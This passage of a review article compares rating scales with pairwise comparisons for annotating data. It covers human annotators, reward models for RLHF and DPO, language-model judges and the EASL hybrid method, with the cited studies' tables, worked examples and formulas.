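Shah and colleagues advise researchers to try both formats on a few items with known answers, estimate the noise in each and then apply their bounds. Since the bounds rarely settle the matter, it is more useful to compare the final scores at equal cost. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, describe a design that other projects could adapt:

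1. Draw a random sample from the real collection, so that rare and hard-to-separate items are as common as they will be in the project. If there are no true answers, get reference scores from a separate group of careful annotators.
2. Use different but similar items for each format, because people judge familiar items faster. Walland and Benton gave examiners a separate set of 150 essays for each method, with matching distributions of marks, and varied the order of the methods.
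3. Have the software record how long each judgment takes, including reading time but excluding breaks.
4. Collect more judgments per item than the project can afford. Then delete some at random, recompute the scores and repeat. Walland and Benton started with about 20 comparisons per essay and went down to four, averaging over 100 random deletions. This shows how quality changes with the time spent on each item.
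5. Adjust the direct scores for each annotator's level and spread before comparing the formats, if the batches are large enough. Otherwise comparisons benefit from a statistical model and the scores don't.

Suppose a project has 6,000 comments and 100 hours of annotators' time, and in the pilot a slider rating takes 10 seconds and a comparison takes 15. Annotators can make either 36,000 ratings (six per comment) or 24,000 comparisons (with each comment appearing in eight). The researchers should check whether six ratings or eight comparisons per comment come closer to the reference scores in the pilot.

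The measure of quality should match how the project will use the labels. For a ranking, it could be the share of pairs in the correct order. A platform that hides comments above a certain score should count how many comments end up on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the platform uses comparisons, it should also include the cost of finding that cut-off.

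## What does the format change when language models are trained on human feedback?

Chatbot developers often adjust their language models using human judgments of the models' answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developers then train a reward model to give each answer a latent score. Training reduces the loss −ln *p* for each pair, where *p* is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the annotator's choice. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, *p* is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, *p* is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

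Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. An answer's score is based on how much more probable the answer is under the model than it was before training. With ratings, developers can instead train a reward model by regression to predict the human rating of each answer.

Early researchers mostly collected choices between responses. According to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), these researchers worried that scores would be noisy, poorly calibrated and tiring to give. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gives the example of a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare, which is hard to rate on a scale. It is probably easier to say which of two such poems is better.

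### Do ratings and choices favour the same answers?

Bansal and colleagues collected both formats for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format and checked whether the ratings implied the same preference as the choices:

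| | Choices: equal | Choices: first answer | Choices: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Ratings: first answer** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: second answer** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The formats agreed on only 40.6% of pairs, hence the paper's headline finding that they disagree about 60% of the time. When GPT-3.5 did the same tasks, the formats disagreed on 58% of pairs.

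The formats conflict less than the headline result suggests, since they favoured opposite answers in just 14.2% of pairs. In another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Disagreements between a tie and a winner are also common among people who use the same format. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were of this kind.

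Bansal and colleagues also measured how often different people made the same choice. They compared one worker's choice with the majority of three others, gave half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table the same way gives 40.6% plus half of 45%, or 63.1%, so ratings and choices agreed about as well as choices by different people did. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the table combines three people's judgments on each side, which should increase agreement. The format may well change some preferences, but much of the 60% disagreement between ratings and choices is probably ordinary disagreement between people.

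The formats matched much better when the same people used both. In the dataset Wang and colleagues studied, annotators first rated two answers to the same prompt, then said which they preferred and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. Annotators may have made their choices fit the ratings they had just given, so this figure probably overstates how well the formats agree. Even so, in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one answer. Choices can therefore be consistent with the ratings and still reveal differences too small for a five-point scale.

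### The reasons annotators gave

To find out why the formats sometimes conflict, Bansal and colleagues asked separate groups of raters and choosers to explain their judgments. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules on its length and how often it could name two people. Neither answer followed the rules. Two of three choosers preferred the longer answer, and one of them called the shorter answer "kind of boring in comparison". The raters gave the longer answer 2 out of 7 and the shorter one 4, mainly because the longer one broke more rules.

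In this example, raters checked each answer against the instructions, while one chooser was drawn to a difference that stood out when the answers were side by side. It is hard to generalise from this because the paper's abstract describes roughly the opposite pattern, with raters favouring dense answers and choosers favouring accuracy. Pairs also tended to be closer when ratings and choices favoured different answers, with an average rating gap of 1.28 points, compared with 1.58 when they favoured the same one. Small differences in what people pay attention to can easily change the result for such close pairs.

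In a further test, annotators saw two answers together but rated each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these ratings disagreed with those from separate ratings in 58% of pairs, so the mismatch remained even when annotators scored the answers instead of choosing between them. Seeing the answers together may change people's judgments, although ordinary disagreement could again explain much of the 58%.

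### Evaluations can favour their own format

The format also matters when developers test the finished model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. For each new prompt, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and a reward model selected the best. People then judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using either choices or ratings.

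When people evaluated responses by choosing between them, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 45.1% with the choice-trained reward model, but only to 39.2% with the rating-trained one. When people gave ratings instead, the win rate rose by 4.3 percentage points with the choice-trained model and 5.0 with the rating-trained one. The choice-trained model was clearly ahead in the first evaluation, but with 553 prompts, the 0.7-point difference in the second could easily be chance.

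The evidence is stronger when GPT-3.5 is the evaluator. The researchers repeated the experiment with a different network as the reward model. The rating-trained version won 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 gave ratings, and the choice-trained version won 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 made choices. The pattern remained when they converted the ratings to choices and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the difference in training methods doesn't explain it. A developer who both trains and evaluates with choices may therefore overestimate how much the model has improved. Evaluating with both formats would reveal this.

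### Two developers who agree on every pair

Even perfectly consistent choices may lack information that training needs. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, but a developer has to choose a model that will answer many prompts. If one model is better on some prompts and another on others, the developer needs to know how much each difference matters.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the best available model from such choices alone. Their proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical question and model B writes the better cover letter. Two developers agree on both points but attach different importance to them:

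| | Value of A's better medical answer | Value of B's better letter | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First developer** | 10 | 1 | A |
| **Second developer** | 1 | 3 | B |

Both developers produce the same data, in which A wins on the medical question and B wins on the letter. A training method that uses only these choices must select the same model for both developers, so it selects the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more choices doesn't help, because those would also be the same for both developers.

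The result concerns the worst case. If a developer can build a model that gives the better answer to both prompts, there is no conflict and choices are enough. Whitfill and Slocum argue that conflicts do occur in practice, because a trained model has to stay fairly close to the original. They tracked the loss on 100 test prompts during DPO training and found that it ended higher than it began on 27% of them, although the average fell. This is some evidence for their argument, but the model hadn't trained on these prompts, so some of the increases may be failures to generalise.

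The Bradley-Terry model can estimate the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer. Training datasets usually contain only one choice per pair, so a reward model has to estimate those frequencies from other pairs. Even exact frequencies wouldn't measure how much a difference matters, because almost everyone would reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, just as they would reject one with dangerous medical advice.

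Whitfill and Slocum also argue, less convincingly, that the amounts their annotators gave don't follow the logistic distribution that Bradley-Terry implies. Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic curve for the noise in each choice, which doesn't determine how the gaps between answers are distributed across a dataset.

There are other ways around the theorem. Annotators could say which of two improvements matters more, such as the medical correction or the better letter. This judgment is still ordinal, but it compares differences across prompts. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings can determine the values up to the choice of zero and unit. A developer may also not need the best model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) agrees that choices can't identify it exactly, but points out that a model trained on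 them may come close.

### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask annotators for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs and informally estimated that it took only slightly longer than just choosing the better answer. This format is both relative and cardinal, since the annotator compares two answers and gives an amount. Whitfill and Slocum then trained models with a version of DPO that fits the difference between two answers' scores to the stated amount, whereas ordinary DPO uses only which answer the annotator preferred.

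The first test used two simple "models" that differed on three prompts, without training a full language model. Annotators gave amounts for each prompt and then said which model they preferred overall. Selecting a model by the amounts matched this overall preference in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for choices alone. The two methods selected different models in 48 cases, and the amounts matched the overall preference in 91.7% of those.

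That is direct evidence that the amounts contain useful information, but it probably overstates their benefit. The same people gave the amounts and the overall verdicts, so they may have based the verdicts on the amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after seeing promising results, and selecting a design this way tends to exaggerate its effect.

In another test, a reward model simulated the preferences. Training on the exact differences between its scores gave about 50% more reward than training only on which answer scored higher. This shows how useful preference strength could be if annotators reported it without error.

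The researchers also trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the human data:

| Measure | Choices only | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

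As the theory predicts, the amounts helped most on pairs that annotators considered important, and the model did worse on style. But guessing would give 50% in the first row, so neither version learned much about which answers people prefer. The results also depend heavily on a setting that controls how far the model can move from the original. A lower value changed the first row to 50.0% and 65.0%, and a higher one reduced both methods to 34.0%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, the gain is large in relative terms but only 2.1 percentage points, and the paper gives no margin of error.

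The method also relies on strong assumptions about money. The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and real payments, but people have little experience of buying single chatbot answers. The amounts may also not reflect what matters to a developer, since someone might pay very little to remove an insult aimed at a group they don't belong to.

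The amounts must also mean the same thing to different people. A dollar is worth less to someone with more money, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. Like standardising ratings, this also removes real differences, such as the difference between someone who cares a lot about most answers and someone who hardly cares about any. Economists have long disagreed about whether the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, as *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) recounts. The problem is less serious if all the annotators are trying to represent one developer's priorities, which is how Whitfill and Slocum interpret their data. Still, their five annotators agreed with one another only about 67% of the time on a separate set of pairs.

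### Graded choices and combined formats

A simpler option is to ask whether an answer is slightly better or much better. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) argues that this is often easier than giving an amount and notes that many datasets already include such grades. Wang and colleagues tested how much they help by training reward models on ratings and on graded choices for the same answers. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers:

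| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Choices without grades | 91.5% |
| Choices weighted by grade | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7% |

In the weighted version, a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Weighted choices did about as well as ratings, and the 0.3-point gap between them could easily be chance. Combining the formats gave the best result, but the improvement over ratings alone was small and required both sets of labels.

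The grades made even less difference to the final language model. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train a model with ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B, and it scored 52.8 on Arena-Hard without the grades and 52.9 with them, with a margin of error of about 3 points. This is a reason not to expect large gains just from recording the strength of each preference. It doesn't refute Whitfill and Slocum, because three grades give less information about importance than an amount of money does.

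Weights of 1, 2 and 3 are also arbitrary. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the grades as ordered labels and learns the boundaries between them from the data. Suppose the learned boundary between "slightly better" and "much better" is at a reward difference of 1.5, and differences between −0.3 and 0.3 count as ties. If the first answer's reward is 1 point higher than the second's, the model predicts a 38% chance that the annotator calls the first much better, 29% slightly better, 12% equal and 21% worse. The predicted grade was within one level of the annotator's about 85% of the time, and the method matched or beat fixed weights on several benchmarks.

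Annotators' reports of how strongly they prefer an answer may be less useful than agreement between annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues used a dataset with four judgments of each pair to train reward models that rank pairs by strength of preference. Using stated strength improved accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points, and using response time didn't help. But agreement mostly reflects how easy it is to see which answer is better. It would be high for both the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice, so it can't replace a measure of importance.

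Ratings have a practical advantage even when accuracy is similar. In Wang and colleagues' data, 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt, so a developer can use a rating-trained model to discard every answer that scores below 3. Their best choice-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only when compared with scores for other answers to the same prompt. Newer methods, such as those in *PaTaRM* (2025) and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), use choices to train models that score one answer at a time. These models are more convenient to use, but their scores still have no fixed zero.

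### When the preference itself is unstable

All these methods assume that annotators have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often don't have one. The researchers searched two feedback datasets for very similar items that the same annotator had scored on a 100-point scale. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points.

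In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, 19.9% of the pairs were inconsistent. The figure was 35.7% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, but this overstates the problem because the researchers themselves judged one prompt to be more harmful in four of the seven pairs. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

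One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases of inconsistent judgments on identical text. They classified 57% as "non-attitudes", where the annotator had no real opinion but answered anyway, and 32% as "constructed preferences", where the annotator formed an opinion on the spot and different considerations came to mind each time. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

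These categories depend on how the researchers interpreted the texts, which the scores can't confirm. Annotators may also have changed how they used the scale, perhaps because the same greeting looked better after a run of poor answers. The study therefore shows that scores are unstable, but it doesn't show that choices would be unstable too.

Other evidence suggests choices are unstable too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but the sample is too small to be confident about the difference. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that qualified evaluators often contradicted themselves when choosing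 between complex, high-quality answers.

If people form preferences as they answer, different formats may also lead them to form different preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 study by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, in which people chose one option over another but gave a higher number to the one they rejected. Ratings and choices could then conflict even if each were perfectly repeatable, and neither would necessarily reflect a true preference.

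Removing inconsistent annotators is a risky solution. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which PluriHarms interprets as a sign that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering may favour people who use the top of the scale. PluriHarms leaves open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

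They also suggest repeating a small share of items, which is cheaper than checking every annotation and works for scores, choices and willingness to pay. If annotators often change their answers on the repeats, the developer can clarify the instructions or give those items less weight in training.

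## Does the advantage of comparison hold when the annotator is a language model?

Language models now do much of the rating that crowdworkers used to do. Developers use the models' scores or comparisons to rank chatbots, choose among drafts and train new models.

Several reasons why people compare more consistently than they score don't apply to a model judge. If one model rates every item, there is no second annotator whose scores have a different level or spread. If each item goes to the model in a separate conversation, earlier items and fatigue can't affect the score. Comparison therefore has fewer inconsistencies to correct. Comparison still helps models tell similar items apart, mainly because their scores are coarse, but it also introduces errors that scoring largely avoids.

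### Scores that bunch and tie

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. Each model rated every answer ten times, at a setting that allows some randomness. Even the most stable models gave their own most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and others managed 40% to 50%. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, so many pairs tied. The table compares the ratings of two models with GPT-4's preferences, which served as the reference:

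| Model | Scale | Preferred answer scores higher | Tie | Rejected answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale broke many ties. Llama broke most of them correctly, but InternLM broke about as many incorrectly as correctly, so the extra steps were no better than chance for that model.

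Even a longer scale leaves many ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and two similar answers to the same prompt tied 66.5% of the time. Landesberg then tested both scoring and direct comparison on 7,000 pairs. Scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, while GPT-5 declared a tie in only 3.9% of direct comparisons. Direct comparison also often detected differences that the scores missed. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference favoured one answer. Direct comparison picked a winner in nearly all of these pairs, and 78.5% of its picks matched the reference.

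Choosing the answer with the higher score achieved 21.1% of the improvement that perfect choices would bring over random ones, and choosing by comparison achieved 61.2%. The sample included 500 very easy pairs, which raised both figures. The reference scores came with the dataset and may not be human ratings. In stricter tests with four candidate answers, comparison didn't always help.

Tests that pool answers to different prompts can hide this weakness in a judge. In Landesberg's main dataset, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get worse answers from every model, and a judge that gives those answers lower scores will look accurate overall even if it can't tell which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

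### Tests against exam results and crowd judgments

Exam questions provide a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because exam boards know how often real candidates answered each one correctly. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, used 667 questions from the US licensing exam for doctors and 528 from the one for physician assistants. Six models with downloadable weights rated each question's difficulty once, from 0 to 100. They also compared each question with about 40 others, in both orders, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the verdicts into scores. The table gives the rank correlation with actual difficulty for three of the models:

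| Model | Exam | One rating | 5 comparisons | 40 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Doctors | 0.349 | 0.384 | 0.424 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Physician assistants | 0.411 | 0.402 | 0.439 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Doctors | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.396 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Physician assistants | 0.249 | 0.296 | 0.348 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Doctors | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.174 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Physician assistants | 0.154 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

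With 40 comparisons per question, comparison did better in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and exam. But each question then appeared in about 80 verdicts and received only one rating, an imbalance much like the one in the human studies. With five comparisons per question, or ten verdicts, comparison did better in nine of the 12. The prompts also differed, since the model played an exam candidate when comparing and an experienced question writer when rating. The results favour comparison, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from the format.

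The model's capability may matter more than whether it rates or compares questions. Xiong and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5, a more capable commercial model, rate each held-out question once. Its ratings correlated with difficulty at 0.443 and 0.488 on the two exams. The smaller models' best predictions, which combined comparisons with other information, correlated at 0.447 and 0.494. Opus 5 made no comparisons, so it is unclear whether comparing questions would have improved its results.

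For more subjective qualities, the reference has to come from people. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 models repeat 13,952 comparisons of arguments that crowdworkers had already judged for logic, persuasiveness and contribution to the debate. Scores from the best model, Llama-70B, had a rank correlation of 0.477 with the crowd's. Its individual verdicts matched the crowdworkers' 53% of the time, compared with 47% for always answering "A". Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so errors in the human labels probably lower both measures.

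The models' verdicts were stable, with at most 7.75% of labels differing across three runs. Ocampo and colleagues didn't collect direct scores, so their study shows that model comparisons can partly reproduce a human ranking, but not that they do so better than direct scores would.

### The order of the two answers

Comparison adds a source of error that a single rating doesn't have, namely the position bias that Norman and colleagues found in two model judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested 13 models on 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard version they all came from one model. The study recorded how often a judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places, and how often its preferred answer was also the one it scored higher:

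| Judge | Verdict changes, easy | Verdict changes, hard | Scores match choices, easy | Scores match choices, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | not measured | not measured |

The human figures come from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions. A different student judged each pair in the reversed order, so the human figures include disagreement between people, whereas each model's figure comes from a single judge. A student who judged both orders might well have been more consistent.

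Scores and choices matched in fewer than half of the hard pairs for every model. Many of the scores probably tied while the comparison produced a winner, since without ties the models would usually have chosen the answer they scored lower, which is implausible. The low agreement therefore probably reflects coarse scores more than conflicting opinions.

The study also counted how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question (15 pairs in both orders) would have to change to give a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, the average was 4.1. Pairs whose verdict changed when their order was swapped account for at least 3.75 of these, so circular preferences seem to add little. When the judge wrote down its criteria once per question and applied them to every pair, swapping the order changed 16.1% fewer verdicts. This suggests that judges, to some extent, apply different standards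 to different pairs, as people may do.

Verdicts can also vary by chance. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own most common verdict. Most questions had a much lower rate, but eight per model had a rate above 20%. The answers had average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so many of the unstable verdicts may have been guesses between nearly equal answers. The order of the answers also varied at random, so the 13.6% includes order effects as well as chance. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the verdict of all 50 runs with 95% probability.

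The usual remedy for order effects is to run every pair in both orders. Xiong and colleagues gave a question a win if both verdicts favored it, and gave each question half a win if the verdicts conflicted. This cancels a fixed preference for one position, but it doubles the number of judgments and can't show which item ranks higher when the verdicts conflict. Agreement between the two orders also doesn't guarantee accuracy. On the physician assistant exam, Gemma 3 gave the same verdict in both orders for 82% of pairs, but only 54% of those verdicts were right.

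### Style over substance

Seeing two answers together can also draw a judge's attention to differences in style rather than content. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chatbot answers and had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more learned and wordy, or more flattering, without changing its content. Four judge models then judged the pairs again. The rewritten answer won about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% when the researchers derived the preference from separate scores.

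Coarse scores could explain part of this gap, because a judge that gives both answers a 6 may still do so after one of them really improves. The rewriting may also have made some answers clearer. Tripathi and colleagues avoided both problems in a second test. They used answers that either followed or broke formatting rules, which a program can check, and made the rule-breaking answers more assertive. Two larger judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, then became much worse at picking the correct answer in comparisons, especially when the other answer broke only one or two rules. Their scores still ranked the answers about as accurately as before.

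When two answers followed the rules equally well but differed in style, the four judges called them equal in 2% to 7% of comparisons but gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. A tie is the correct result here, whereas ties in Landesberg's experiment hid real differences. Whether forcing a choice helps therefore depends on how often the items really differ in the quality being judged.

An earlier study had found a similar trade-off. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, measured how often models agreed with human preferences on 1,131 ordinary pairs of answers and on 319 deceptive pairs, in which the worse answer looked better but didn't follow the instruction:

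| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparisons | Deceptive pairs, scores | Deceptive pairs, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparison did better on ordinary pairs and worse on deceptive ones. The researchers used whole-number scores for the ordinary pairs, so ties probably explain some of comparison's advantage there. On the deceptive pairs, its disadvantage shrank from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, so more capable judges may be harder to mislead. These models and the four that Tripathi and colleagues tested are now old, so the size of the problem in current models is uncertain.

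Jeong and colleagues also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on deceptive pairs. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the weaknesses of the worse answer but chosen it anyway. Having GPT-4o mini assess each answer separately before comparing them raised its accuracy on deceptive pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs by about 3 points.

### Finer scores from token probabilities

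A developer can often get a finer score without any comparison. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. When the model is about to give a rating, the developer can read off the probability of each number and compute the average:

score = Σ *i* × *p*(*i*)

Here *p*(*i*) is the probability of the rating *i*. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for two answers:

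| | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First answer** | 10% | 60% | 30% | 8.2 |
| **Second answer** | 30% | 60% | 10% | 7.8 |

The most likely rating is 8 for both answers, so a developer who takes only that rating sees a tie, although the first answer has a higher average.

Repeated sampling estimates the same averages less precisely. With ten samples per answer, the standard error is about 0.19 for each mean and about 0.27 for the gap between them, which is large for a true gap of 0.4. Token probabilities give the exact averages in a single run, but some commercial models don't provide them. If the model writes out its reasoning first, token probabilities also miss some of the uncertainty, because the reasoning has already largely determined the verdict. Repeated sampling captures this uncertainty, since the reasoning may differ between runs.

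Girrbach and colleagues found that probability-weighted scores generally matched or beat ordinary ten-point ratings at predicting which answer people or GPT-4 preferred, by up to five percentage points on average. The method failed completely for Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, because it didn't follow the instruction to output only a number. The researchers also asked models whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. This worked well for choosing between answers, but most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they correlated poorly with human and GPT-4 ratings of single answers.

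The probabilities a model assigns to its comparisons can also be misleading. Landesberg checked GPT-5's confidence in its choices against how often they were right. The token probabilities were off by an average of 27 percentage points, and the probabilities the model had to state in words were off by 12.

### A model's spread is not human disagreement

Running a model repeatedly is more like asking one annotator the same question many times than like asking a crowd, so the spread of its ratings is not a reliable estimate of how much people would disagree. A model that handles a dialect poorly could rate a friendly remark in that dialect 6 out of 7 for toxicity in every run. People who know the dialect might rate it 1 and others 6. The model's ratings would then have no spread, even though people's ratings would differ widely.

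The spread also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the output is. At temperature *T*, the probability of each rating is proportional to *p*(*i*)^(1/*T*), where *p*(*i*) is its probability at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% into about 2%, 78% and 20%. At 0, the model gives the most likely rating nearly every time. The developer can therefore remove almost all of the spread even if people's opinions of the item stay the same.

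Using several models doesn't solve the problem either. Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on only 76% of questions, so repeating one model misses differences between models. But those differences come from how companies built and trained the models, and needn't resemble differences between groups of people. A model's spread may still help predict where people disagree, but researchers would have to check this against several people's ratings of the same items.

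## Can a rating scale be combined with comparison?

A hybrid format keeps one scale for all items and lets annotators see other items while they score. The scale provides a fixed zero, which comparisons lack, and seeing other items is meant to reduce differences in how annotators use the scale. Suppose Ana and Ben both see an example comment fixed at 4, and both think the mildest of their three comments is less toxic than the example. Ben can then no longer give that comment a 5.

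### EASL

Sakaguchi and Van Durme call their hybrid EASL, for Efficient Annotation of Scalar Labels. An annotator sees five items together and scores each one, and software rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. For each item, the software keeps a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that represents how plausible each score is, given the ratings so far. Two numbers, *α* and *β*, determine its shape. Both start at 1, which makes the curve flat, and each new score *s* changes them as follows:

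*α* becomes *α* + *s*

*β* becomes *β* + (1 − *s*)

The item's current score is the peak of the curve, (*α* − 1)/(*α* + *β* − 2). The variance, *αβ*/((*α* + *β*)²(*α* + *β* + 1)), measures how uncertain that score is. If a comment has received scores of 0.8 and 0.6, *α* is 2.4, *β* is 1.6, the peak is at 0.70 and the variance is 0.048. A third score of 0.9 moves the peak to 0.77 and lowers the variance to 0.037.

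The work proceeds in rounds:

1. The software picks the fifth of the items with the highest variance.
2. For each of these items, it draws four companions from the remaining items, favouring those with similar current scores.
3. Annotators score the sets of five, and the software updates the distributions before the next round.

The chance of drawing a companion is proportional to its "match quality", a formula borrowed from a system that pairs video game players of similar skill:

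*q* = √(2*γ*²/*c*²) × e^(−*d*²/2*c*²)

Here *d* is the gap between the two items' current scores, *c*² is 2*γ*² plus the two variances, and *γ* is a constant that the researchers set to 0.1. A comment at 0.7 is about five times as likely to get a companion at 0.6 as to get one at 0.1 when each comment has two scores, and about 37 times as likely when each has ten. As scores accumulate, annotators therefore spend less time on pairs whose order is already obvious.

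Because *α* and *β* start at 1, the peak of the curve is always the mean of the item's scores. EASL's final scores are therefore ordinary averages, and any benefit must come from which items annotators score and what they see beside them. The variance doesn't measure disagreement, since four scores of 0.5 give the same curve as scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1. In each round, the software mainly selects items that have few scores or lie near the middle of the scale.

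### Did EASL save work?

Sakaguchi and Van Durme compared EASL with scoring one item at a time and with an online pairwise ranking method. The ranking method also used sets of five items but kept only their order, which gives ten pairwise results per set. It then adjusted the items' scores, making larger changes for more surprising results.

In one experiment, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged how common 150 English verbs are, and the researchers compared the scores with the verbs' frequency in a large collection of texts. Two rounds of EASL ordered the verbs about as well as three separate ratings per verb. In another experiment, workers placed 150 political statements on a scale from very conservative to very liberal, and the researchers compared the scores with the average of seven earlier ratings. Four EASL ratings per statement did about as well as six separate ones. By these figures,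 a project using EASL could annotate about 50% more items with the same number of scores.

The saving in money or time is less certain. The researchers paid five times as much for a set of five as for a single item, but they didn't report whether a set took five times as long. The number of annotations is also unclear. They say it was the same for both methods, but ten ratings for each of 150 items make 1,500 scores, while the 20 sets of five they report per round make only 1,000 over ten rounds.

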